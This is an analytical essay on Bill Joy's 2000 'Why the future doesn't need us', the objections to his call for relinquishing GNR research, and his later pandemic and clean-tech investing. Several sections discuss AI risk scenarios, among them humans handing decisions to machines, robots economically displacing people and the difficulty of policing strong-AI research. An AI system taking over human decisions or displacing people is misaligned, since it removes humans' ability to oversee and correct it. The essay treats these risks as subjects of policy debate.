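# Bill Joy's move from technology warnings to clean-tech investing

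## Joy's 2000 essay and the case for relinquishment

Bill Joy is an American computer engineer who co-founded Sun Microsystems. In April 2000, while he was Sun's chief scientist, he published an essay in Wired arguing that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could cause human extinction, and that scientists should give up some of the research. He campaigned on the subject for a few years, abandoned a follow-up book, and in 2005 joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. There he came to specialise in clean tech, meaning technologies that cut pollution, emissions or the use of resources. Whether that move was a retreat from his warnings depends partly on what he had originally asked for.

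Joy wrote as an insider. According to Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, he took an engineering degree at Michigan in 1975. He went on to Berkeley, where he led the design of its version of the Unix operating system, which became a standard in research and teaching. He left in 1982 to help found Sun, where he worked on the programming language Java, and from 1997 he co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. Markoff (2000), who covered the essay for the New York Times, noted that warnings like Joy's had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had also written a much more cheerful cover article for Fortune's issue of 6 March 2000. He told Markoff that the Fortune article dealt with the short term and the Wired essay with the long term.

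### From a hotel bar to Wired

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a day in autumn 1998 at George Gilder's Telecosm technology conference. He was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle had just shared a panel and were still arguing. Kurzweil held that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, the mathematician Dembski (2021), who moderated the conference's discussion of Kurzweil's ideas, places the event at Lake Tahoe. In *The 21st Century*, Kurzweil (2001) also remembered the bar and said he had expected his exchanges with Searle to cause more of a stir.

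Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but it worried him coming from Kurzweil, who had a record of building what he imagined. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where Joy found a long passage about humans handing their decisions to machines. Kurzweil waited until the next page to identify its author as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. He began showing it to friends before telling them who wrote it. He flew to Los Angeles to show it to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

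Joy also changed his mind about hardware. He had expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to run out around 2010, and physicists had convinced him years before that nanotechnology might not work any time soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy now expected chips to keep improving for another thirty years, which would make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He thought that would be enough to build what Kurzweil had described.

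He tried out the theme that October in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) discussed gene manipulation, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and warned that small groups would be able to use the new technologies. He asked for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become, but did not yet propose stopping anything. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) reported that Joy spent six months on the Wired essay and meant it to recall the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

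### The argument, premise by premise

The essay discusses Joy's childhood, Star Trek and his grandmother's views on antibiotics. He never listed his premises, but they can be put in order.

The argument starts from self-replication, the ability of an organism or machine to make copies of itself. Joy grouped three fields under the letters GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with "robotics" including the intelligent machines now called AI. He thought their products, unlike earlier weapons, could all multiply. An engineered virus, for example, can spread from a single release, while a bomb goes off only once. Joy knew the effect from computer networks, where a runaway program at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, and he expected far worse in the physical world. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, conducted by Walker for the Wild Duck Review, Joy compared an engineered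 replicator to flu, which controls its own copying once it has passed to a second person, and a self-copying robot to a wild species such as the rabbit.

Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale work. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would need none of this, so individuals with the right knowledge could use them to cause mass destruction. He coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this threat. He told Walker that the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear because all three fields were turning into branches of computing.

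The contrast holds up well for the past. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, a paper Joy cited, the biologist Meselson (1999) wrote that the main American germ-weapons centre had some 250 buildings and 3,400 employees by the end of the Second World War. The claim about individuals was a forecast, and Meselson only partly agreed with it. He too thought biotechnology could put mass destruction in many hands, but he expected the outcome to depend more on the policies of the leading states than on lone misanthropes and cults.

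Joy's third premise was that companies were developing GNR, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories. Most people would welcome the companies' aims, such as treating disease and improving crops. No state could therefore confine the work to a government laboratory like Los Alamos, and competition would advance it in small steps, each sensible on its own. He added that no one stood to profit from publicising the dangers.

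Joy thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030 and a breakthrough in assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Assemblers are hypothetical nanoscale machines that would build things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. Genetic engineering had already arrived, with about 50 modified crops approved for unlimited release in the United States. These dates matter to Joy's argument because a slower schedule would leave time to develop other remedies. He also expected the decisive step to come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had, and to be irreversible, because people can freely copy ideas, unlike uranium. He relied on other people's guesses for the size of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of survival.

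Joy arrived at relinquishment by rejecting the alternatives. One was to leave Earth and colonise the galaxy with self-copying probes. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the majority of humanity left behind, and he suspected that the dangers would follow the colonists anyway. Another was to build defensive shields. He compared these to the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of that programme, thought the idea that it could protect the whole country was nonsense. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had introduced Joy to nanotechnology in the 1980s, had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disorder. In the interview with Walker he argued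 more generally that a defender against engineered viruses has to stop every one of them, including those nobody has seen before.

This is the least supported part of the essay. Joy argued against shields for missiles and for nanotechnology, then extended his conclusion to genetics and robotics in two sentences, without naming a vaccine or detection system whose side effects would be as bad as a plague. His case for relinquishment also depends on ruling out all the alternatives, but he gave regulation only a footnote. In it, he cited David Forrest, who had written on regulating nanotechnology and argued that strict legal liability would in theory rule out the work because no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. That left government regulation, which did not comfort Joy. He later returned to liability, proposing that people doing risky work be required to insure against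 catastrophe.

### Four different dangers

Joy moved between quite different catastrophes, sometimes within a page, and they do not all rest on the same premises.

Joy's main worry about genetic engineering was deliberate misuse. In Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, a molecular biologist driven mad by the murder of his family builds a disease that kills selectively. Joy thought real biologists would soon be able to do the same, and remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician.

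Joy also thought a simple laboratory accident could set off a disaster that Drexler had imagined, in which artificial bacteria, tougher than real ones, spread like pollen and turned the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, uses the term "global ecophagy" instead and traces the warning to Drexler's 1986 book. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen, partly because policing does so little to prevent one.

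Kaczynski's passage describes no failure of that kind. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually the system grows too complex for humans to run, and switching it off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also described a second scenario, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large machines and no longer needs everyone else's labour. This scenario fits awkwardly with Joy's fear of knowledge-enabled mass destruction, which was about power spreading to individuals rather than concentrating in a small group.

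Joy took the last danger, displacement, from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought taxes and laws might delay this, perhaps for a long time, but that robots would eventually replace humans.

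| Danger | Joy's main example | Does it need self-replication? | Does it need know-how in many hands? | Does it need machines that outdo people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Herbert's plague | Yes, to turn one release into an epidemic | Yes | No |
| Accident | Drexler's gray goo | Yes | No; one laboratory is enough, though more laboratories raise the odds | No |
| Dependence | Kaczynski's passage | No | No | Yes |
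| Displacement | Moravec's robot industries | Only in that robots must be able to multiply, by copying themselves or through factories | No | Yes |

AI was therefore one of three concerns, and Joy did not rank it first. He wrote that destructive self-replication, above all, should give people pause, which suggests he worried most about misuse and accidents. Yet his title refers to humans becoming obsolete, he opened with Kurzweil's robots, and his two longest quotations, from Kaczynski and Moravec, are about intelligent machines. This matters for his remedy, which relies on inspectors and whistleblowers who might catch a company concealing work on a pathogen. They would find little to expose in Kaczynski's scenario, where people make every fatal decision openly and each one looks like an improvement.

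### How relinquishment was to work

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His cautionary example was the atomic scientists, who started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb. They carried on after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, to which the Manhattan Project's scientific leader Robert Oppenheimer contributed, proposed that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency, which Joy considered an early form of relinquishment. A version of the proposal went to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan and failed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had a bomb. Joy concluded that scientists had to think about a technology's consequences before it existed.

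Joy cited germ weapons as an example of successful relinquishment. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them unilaterally and without conditions. Joy closely followed Meselson's explanation of the decision, which was that the American programme was pioneering weapons that were hard to invent but fairly easy to copy, and so was creating new threats to the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Joy hoped that these treaties, with deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, could build a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies.

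Meselson's paper also contains much that Joy left out. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but violated it. According to former officials of the Soviet programme, Moscow thought the American renunciation was a hoax. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk killed nearly 70 people in 1979, and in the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a plant for anthrax bombs at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The convention had no inspectors, no budget and no sanctions. The chemical treaty was much stronger, and its roughly 200 inspectors carried out some 350 inspections in its first two and a half years. But both treaties bind states, while the new danger Joy described came from individuals. Both also prohibit weapons but allow peaceful research, so neither is a precedent for limiting knowledge.

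A closer precedent is a letter that Joy cited only in a note. In April 1997 Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and veteran of the Manhattan Project, wrote to President Clinton urging the government to stop designing new nuclear weapons. In the extracts printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997), he even opposed funding "creative thought" about new categories of them. But his request concerned only what one government should fund, in a field with few private customers.

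Joy admitted that GNR would be harder to police than nuclear weapons had been. Radioactivity is easy to measure, and nuclear technology separated reasonably well into civilian and military uses, which GNR did not. Enforcement would therefore require verification like that for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", online as well as at physical sites, with new protections for intellectual property so that companies would open their work to scrutiny. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He took encouragement from the verification work already under way for the biological convention, but talks on adding monitoring and enforcement broke down at the end of 2001, largely because of American actions, as *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts in Issues in Science and Technology.

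Inspection alone would not be enough, so Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on violators even at great personal sacrifice. He again drew on Bethe. In *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, written fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe had called on scientists everywhere to "cease and desist" from work on weapons of mass destruction, arguing that individuals can influence events by withholding their skills. Unlike a weapons designer, who knows what work to withhold, a geneticist working on a vaccine or a programmer working on speech recognition would need to be told which part of the job was forbidden.

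### What Joy left open

Joy did not specify what should be relinquished. He wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain GNR technologies" but listed none. He did not oppose all genetic engineering, since he thought golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he drew no line between golden rice and the White Plague, and much of the same laboratory knowledge serves both. He gave even less detail about AI. Kurzweil (2000) treated this as the central question in *Promise and Peril*. He accepted relinquishment "at the right level" and asked what level Joy had in mind, taking him to mean whole fields such as nanotechnology. The essay's wording permits that reading and also a much narrower one. Giving up nanotechnology would have affected chemistry and chip-making, while giving up only machines that copy themselves in the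 wild would have put almost nobody out of work in 2000.

Joy also left open who would decide. He wrote that if humanity could agree "as a species" on what it wanted, it might understand what to relinquish. But he named no body that could reach such an agreement and set no level of risk at which research should stop. Nor did he say what should happen to a country that refused, although he considered an arms race over GNR perhaps the greatest risk. He told Walker that the institutions did not exist and that people would have to develop new ones. His practical steps were modest. He had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events and suggested that the American Academy take them up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.

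Joy was not confident that his proposals would work. In the week before publication, he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development, which by his own account made up nearly all of the development taking place. He was still working to make software more reliable because he believed this made the world safer, but he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite.

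## The objections to relinquishment and Joy's replies

Joy's essay drew attention well beyond the computer industry. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), a selection of letters from that summer, the editors wrote that reactions had begun arriving within hours and that members of Congress, Nobel laureates and theologians had joined the discussion. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences promised studies of the kind Joy had asked for. The Register (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the essay's quotation from Kaczynski.

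The Harvard Crimson reported in May 2000 that Joy's theories had attracted attention throughout the technology world, but the response disappointed him. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that very few of the criticisms were well considered and that people did not seem to want to spend much time on the subject. The replies from his own industry support his view to some extent. Neither Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, nor Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, discussed which research to give up. McNealy wrote to Wired that "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking" about the issues, and Karin disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but urged engineers to join the debate.

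Other critics did argue with him in detail, and several of them accepted the dangers and objected to the remedy.

### Whether society has brakes

Joy had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2000) replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that he had looked at technology in isolation and missed the institutions that slow it down and redirect it. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried people living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl drastically slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid (2001) added in a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000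 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100.

They thought genetic engineering was going the same way. Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, but was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops.

These are good examples against the idea that competition always drives a technology forward, but they are weaker against Joy's main fears. A reactor is large and needs a licence, whereas Joy worried that individuals could work on GNR without large facilities. Shoppers can refuse to buy engineered maize, but refusing would not protect them from an engineered virus. Opposition to nuclear power also grew partly out of accidents that most people survived and could learn from. In a letter to Wired, Peter Tabuns of Greenpeace Canada gave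 an example of restraint failing. He wrote that burning fossil fuels was a low-tech practice and the evidence of harm was mounting daily, yet changing course was still extraordinarily hard.

Joy's own answer, as he told Walker, was that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, so society's ways of making collective decisions could not keep up. He gave no basis for the figure, but his argument requires only that a disaster happen before regulators act.

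Brown and Duguid also questioned the danger of self-replication, since anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A seaweed from aquariums had spread across the sea floor off France and California because it found suitable conditions and no predators. Artificial replicators, by contrast, worked only in carefully controlled conditions, according to the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Brown and Duguid concluded that the first such machines would be weak, and that people could control them by controlling the environment they needed. This is a strong reply to the gray goo scenario, at least in its early stages, but it is less reassuring about disease, where the environment is the human population. Brown and Duguid pointed out that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and that its hosts can organise against it. These are reasons to doubt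 that a plague would cause extinction, but Brown and Duguid did not deny that one could still kill many millions.

Brown and Duguid also worried about overreaction. Thomas Malthus had extrapolated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold, and his forecast helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Yet in their first reply they also credited Malthus's warning with helping to prevent the future he predicted. On that view, Joy's campaign was itself one of the checks on technology that he could not see.

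### Verification and cheating

The philosopher Max More led the Extropy Institute, which wanted people to transcend their biological limits through technology. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people but not hateful ones. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, told Wired that only an intrusive, worldwide totalitarian system could seriously delay the technologies.

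The Soviet Union continued its germ-weapons programme under the 1972 convention, so More was right that a ban without verification would not stop a determined cheat.

It is less clear whether the ban left the United States worse off. The country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. By Meselson's reasoning, it also benefited whatever Moscow did, because it stopped inventing weapons for others to copy. That reasoning applies to some of Joy's cases, such as a scientist who does much of an attacker's work by publishing the design of a dangerous virus. It applies poorly to a technology with large commercial or military uses, because a country that stops developing it gives up something it wants. The Soviet case also suggests another use for inspectors, who might have convinced Moscow that the American renunciation was not a hoax.

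In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar McGinnis (2010) applied the objection to artificial intelligence. The world had failed to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, even though a bomb requires a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure. There are many routes to strong AI, meaning machines with general human abilities, and McGinnis thought people could do the research in a garage. Governments would not give up the military advantage, and if the United States did so alone, rogue states would only have more incentive to continue.

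McGinnis turned Joy's own contrast between nuclear weapons and GNR against relinquishment. If a technology needs no large facility, individuals can misuse it and inspectors cannot find it. I know of no better objection, and Joy never fully answered it.

The premise about garages has weakened for AI, though, because companies now train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which are much easier to locate. Anyone can still copy a finished model once its developers release it.

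McGinnis wanted governments to fund "friendly" AI instead, meaning AI that would not use its autonomy to endanger people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, as they do for medical research grants, and the resulting systems might help contain less friendly ones. He admitted that success was not guaranteed, and the plan works only if the safer systems stay ahead.

Joy answered the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that doing nothing was the greater threat to freedom. He told Reiss that fear of terrorism could lead to a police state, and that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. But he also said that centralised surveillance did not work, which is hard to reconcile with his essay's call for verification on an unprecedented scale.

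### Lost cures and narrower bans

Kurzweil's main objection was that relinquishment would sacrifice the technologies' benefits. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also expected a broad ban to drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

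More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. He agreed that relinquishment would be right if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction, but he thought it would require a great deal and not reduce the chance at all. Ageing and disease were already killing everyone one by one, which he called a "serial extinction". These disagreements with Joy were mostly about facts. But More added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival, an argument that will persuade few people who do not already share his values.

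Joy questioned the hurry to get these benefits, telling Reiss that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but clean water does not cure cancer, and some people would die waiting for delayed treatments. He later gave Huang (2006) a better answer in *How much do we need to know?*, saying that people could greatly reduce the risk by handling some information differently, without losing much of their ability to innovate. That is plausible only if the restrictions are narrow.

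Kurzweil had already proposed narrow restrictions, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One came from a draft guideline of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Nanotechnologists would give up only the building of physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator has to receive the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server instead of carrying them. A machine that escapes, or one whose operators stop transmitting, therefore cannot multiply.

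Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, where organisms carry their own genes. It would therefore not protect against engineered disease, the most immediate of the dangers Joy described. Max More also conceded that careless or hostile developers would refuse even fine-grained limits, and he concluded that open societies should speed up development of both the technologies and defences against them.

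Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could work. He estimated that they did damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. In 2003 Joy told Reiss that it was just luck that nobody had sent out a virus that erased people's disk drives, and that "hope is a lousy defense". If he was right, the damage was low partly because attackers had held back. Kurzweil's counter-argument was that society would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. But a person who has caught a fatal disease cannot do the equivalent of disconnecting a computer and restoring its files.

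Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people cannot say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to relinquish. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reprints the argument in extracts from Technology Review. It is a strong objection to giving up a whole field, but a weaker one to withholding instructions for making something already known to be deadly.

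### From faster chips to superior robots

Joy's forecast about robots rested mainly on the growth of computing power. McGinnis listed three conditions for building strong AI: thinking must be possible without a biological brain, the hardware must be powerful enough, and programmers must be able to write the software. Joy had argued that the hardware would be powerful enough, and he relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for most of the rest.

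Critics pointed to gaps in Joy's argument. Dertouzos objected that faster machines would not necessarily be smarter, let alone able to copy themselves. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. They later cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five, and collectively answered zero.

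They were right that Joy's inference was incomplete. But their evidence concerned what machines could do in 2000, and it is now outdated, since AI systems learn, converse and write software. Kurzweil wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who thought the technologies were not feasible.

Searle raised a different objection, which Joy had heard in the hotel bar. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Searle concluded that a computer, too, can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Even if he is right, Moravec's robots could outbid people for land and energy by performing better, without understanding anything.

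McGinnis thought fears like Joy's came from attributing human motives to machines. People put their own welfare first because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI need not have that history. McGinnis considered indifference to human welfare a likelier danger than malice, and expected programmers to fix it more easily. This is a fair criticism of stories about rebellious robots, but Joy's two main scenarios contain no rebellion. In Kaczynski's passage people hand over their decisions voluntarily, and in Moravec's forecast the harm comes from a free market. Programming a machine to give human interests their proper weight has also turned out to be hard.

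### What Joy proposed once pressed

Joy told Reiss that the most interesting criticisms had focused on what to do. He had left solutions out of the essay because they would have made it less striking. Shortly afterwards he published a brief list of suggestions in a Washington Post op-ed, which he wished had received more attention.

Joy repeatedly came back to the idea of a Hippocratic oath for scientists. *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* (Regan, 2000) reported that he had called for one at a conference in Maine, and that the Institute for Social Invention in London already had a text. Scientists who took the institute's oath vowed to apply their skills "only with the utmost respect for the well-being of humanity", and 18 Nobel laureates had signed it. Nigel Albery, writing for the institute, thought the main obstacle was what would happen to scientists who lost their jobs for keeping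 the oath. He described a fund to support alternative institutes that would employ these "refugee" scientists.

Money would not solve all the problems that McGinnis later listed. Many scientists would refuse the oath because they did not accept Joy's forecasts, governments would overrule it for defence, and private industry would tempt people to break it. Even a sincere signatory would struggle to predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI. The London text does not help with that, since almost any researcher could sign it and carry on as before.

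By 2003 Joy was putting more weight on self-policing by scientists. He told Reiss that he was not asking the government to police them, and he named the Pugwash organisation's work on nuclear policy as a model. Asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do, he answered, "Catastrophe." He had come round to much the same view as Stock, one of his critics, who in 2000 had doubted that people would forgo advanced technology unless a disaster came first.

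Joy's most specific proposal was to limit the publication of pathogen genomes. In 2004 Jon Gertner profiled him for the New York Times Magazine. *Bill Joy in NYT*, a summary by JohnHeron on the Foresight Institute's website, says Joy wanted science guilds with the authority to restrict access to dangerous ideas, so that "you couldn't just get the code to the plague or the flu". The following year he and Kurzweil, who had been on opposite sides in 2000, co-wrote a New York Times op-ed about the publication of the 1918 flu genome. Joy told Huang that an article in Science had called the 1918 virus, whose sequence anyone could download, too dangerous to send by courier and had advised laboratories to reconstruct it themselves.

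This was a much narrower form of relinquishment than the essay had suggested. It specified what knowledge to withhold and who would have to withhold it, and it did not require inspecting every laboratory on Earth. It still had drawbacks. Researchers use genomes to develop the vaccines and rapid diagnostic tests that Joy wanted, and by 2006 his firm was raising money for that kind of work. A guild would have to decide which researchers to trust, and it could do little about a sequence that was already online.

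### Putting a price on catastrophe

When Reiss pointed out that markets were still investing heavily in GNR, Joy replied that investors did not have to pay if something went wrong. He proposed catastrophe insurance to make them pay. In JohnHeron's summary, businesses would have to buy this insurance if their peers judged their research risky, and the premiums might bankrupt a company or deter its investors. Joy told Huang that actuaries could take over some of the work of regulators. Dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones. He described this as less regulation and more accountability.

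Requiring laboratories to carry insurance would discourage dangerous work without anyone having to draw up a list of forbidden research. To use invented figures, suppose a laboratory's work has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer would charge at least that much. A laboratory that earned $8 million a year from the work would stop, while one that earned $50 million could save $5 million a year by halving the risk.

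But someone must be able to pay the $1 trillion, and an insurer collecting $10 million a year would need 100,000 years to raise it. Insurers normally pool many separate risks, such as house fires, that rarely all happen at once, but a pandemic causes losses everywhere at the same time. An insurer with $10 billion in assets would go bankrupt after paying one percent of the damage. Since it could never lose more than it had, its own expected loss would be only $100,000 a year, and competition could push the premium down towards that figure. The laboratory would then be paying about a hundredth of the proper price. The estimate of the risk is also unreliable, because there is no record of past disasters to base it on. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year.

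The scheme fails for the worst outcome, extinction. Nobody would be left to pay or make a claim, so the expected payout is zero and a purely commercial insurer would have no reason to charge for the risk.

A government could instead set its own charge. If it valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the same 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction would cost a laboratory $80 billion a year, without counting future generations. Hardly any company could afford that, so the charge would amount to a ban, and the outcome would depend on who estimated the probability. Joy had met a version of this problem in 2000, in Forrest's argument about strict liability. Insurance would also fail to restrain terrorists, because they would not buy it.

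It suits smaller disasters better, and by 2006 Joy was expecting those. He told Huang he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

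## From campaigning to clean-tech investing

After the Wired essay, Joy signed a contract for a book on the same dangers and moved into a New York hotel to write it. In his 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he recalled that friends had told him he was getting depressed. He had a room full of books about plague and about nuclear bombs exploding in New York, where he would be within the blast radius.

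Joy was living in New York on September 11, 2001. He told Huang that Sun had a floor in one of the buildings that fell and that a friend of his was on one of the planes. The next morning he walked out of lower Manhattan past sanitation trucks waiting to take away the rubble.

At TED he said that thousands of people then started writing about the subject, and that he eventually abandoned the book. He had given Reiss a fuller explanation in 2003, when he described two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed any more. The second offered prescriptions, but he was not satisfied with them. He said he was holding off because "you don't get two shots at something like this".

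September 11 therefore explains only what happened to the first manuscript. With the second, Joy ran into the difficulty his critics had raised in 2000, that describing the danger is much easier than saying what to do about it. He also told Reiss that nothing would get done about any of this as long as the Bush administration was in power.

### From Sun to Kleiner Perkins

Joy left Sun in September 2003, after 21 years. In his statement in eWeek's *Co-Founder Bill Joy Departing From Sun* (2003), he gave no reason beyond wanting "to move on to different challenges". He told Reiss that he tried to work on things that would not happen without him, and that being at Sun did not help with all of them. Sun was also struggling, and its shares had lost 95 percent of their value since peaking in 2000. Joy hinted that he might start a company. The opportunities he talked about were in software, and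 he mentioned no plans for a new campaign or work on energy.

Joy joined Kleiner Perkins in January 2005, as Grimes reported in *Silicon Valley Saga*. The firm had been one of Sun's original backers, and its best-known partner, John Doerr, had long sat on Sun's board. According to InternetNews' *Bill Joy Returns to 'Sea Level'*, Joy had put his own money into about two thirds of Kleiner's funds and had brought the firm investment opportunities for years. He had also co-founded a venture firm, HighBAR Ventures, in 1999 (DW, *Is the savior battery nigh?*, 2017), so he was already a venture capitalist when he wrote the essay.

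When Joy joined Kleiner, he planned to help entrepreneurs working on the internet, wireless communications and supercomputing, while taking an interest in energy and resources. "Energy is a new thing," he told InternetNews, and he called himself a generalist. VideoLectures' *Bill Joy*, a later biography, describes him as entering the firm's greentech practice in 2005, but he did not join Kleiner to work on clean tech.

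The same interviewer asked whether Joy's image as an opponent of technology was wrong. Without mentioning robots, Joy answered that he had been pointing out the danger of things like epidemics, and that people had to carefully manage self-replicating technologies, particularly biotechnology.

### The pandemic fund

In February 2006 Kleiner announced a $200 million Pandemic and Bio Defense Fund, which it planned to spend over three years on surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs. It also announced a $600 million general fund, with $100 million of new money for green technologies. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) reprinted the press releases and remarked that one would expect Kleiner to be first, with Joy as a partner.

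Joy traced the fund to his op-ed with Kurzweil about the 1918 flu genome. According to Joy, the op-ed worried Doerr and another partner, Brook Byers, and the firm began studying how prepared the world was for a pandemic. Byers told BioWorld that the risk of bird flu had come up in the previous year's strategic planning, when the partners were looking for areas with "big needs and not much innovation". Joy said the firm had found ten gaps in preparedness, including the lack of rapid tests, of vaccines that companies could make quickly, and of alternatives to Tamiflu, to which the virus was already showing resistance. He hoped to speed up about ten projects and bring them to market within a couple of years.

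Several of the companies did produce something useful, though mostly after that. The table draws on Primack's *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola* (2014) and Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund*, published early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Company | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BioCryst | Flu antivirals | One of its drugs received emergency approval in the United States during the 2009 swine flu outbreak |
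| Trius Therapeutics | Antibiotics for resistant bacteria | Cubist Pharmaceuticals bought it for more than $700 million |
| Breathe Technologies | Portable ventilator | Hill-Rom bought it for $128 million and planned to increase production in 2020 |
| Novavax | Vaccines | It had a candidate COVID-19 vaccine by spring 2020, which regulators later authorised |

Kleiner was one of many investors in these companies, some of which might have done as well without it. None of the four made surveillance networks or rapid tests, which Joy had also wanted.

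The partners' lobbying may have mattered more than their money. Beth Seidenberg, a doctor who helped run the fund, went to Washington once or twice a month to talk to congressional staff about creating BARDA, a federal agency that develops and buys treatments for public health emergencies. The government set it up in 2006. In 2020 BARDA awarded Moderna $483 million for work on its COVID-19 vaccine, more than twice the size of Kleiner's fund. The partners were only some of the people behind the agency, but BARDA's record supports Joy's view that investment could not replace public policy.

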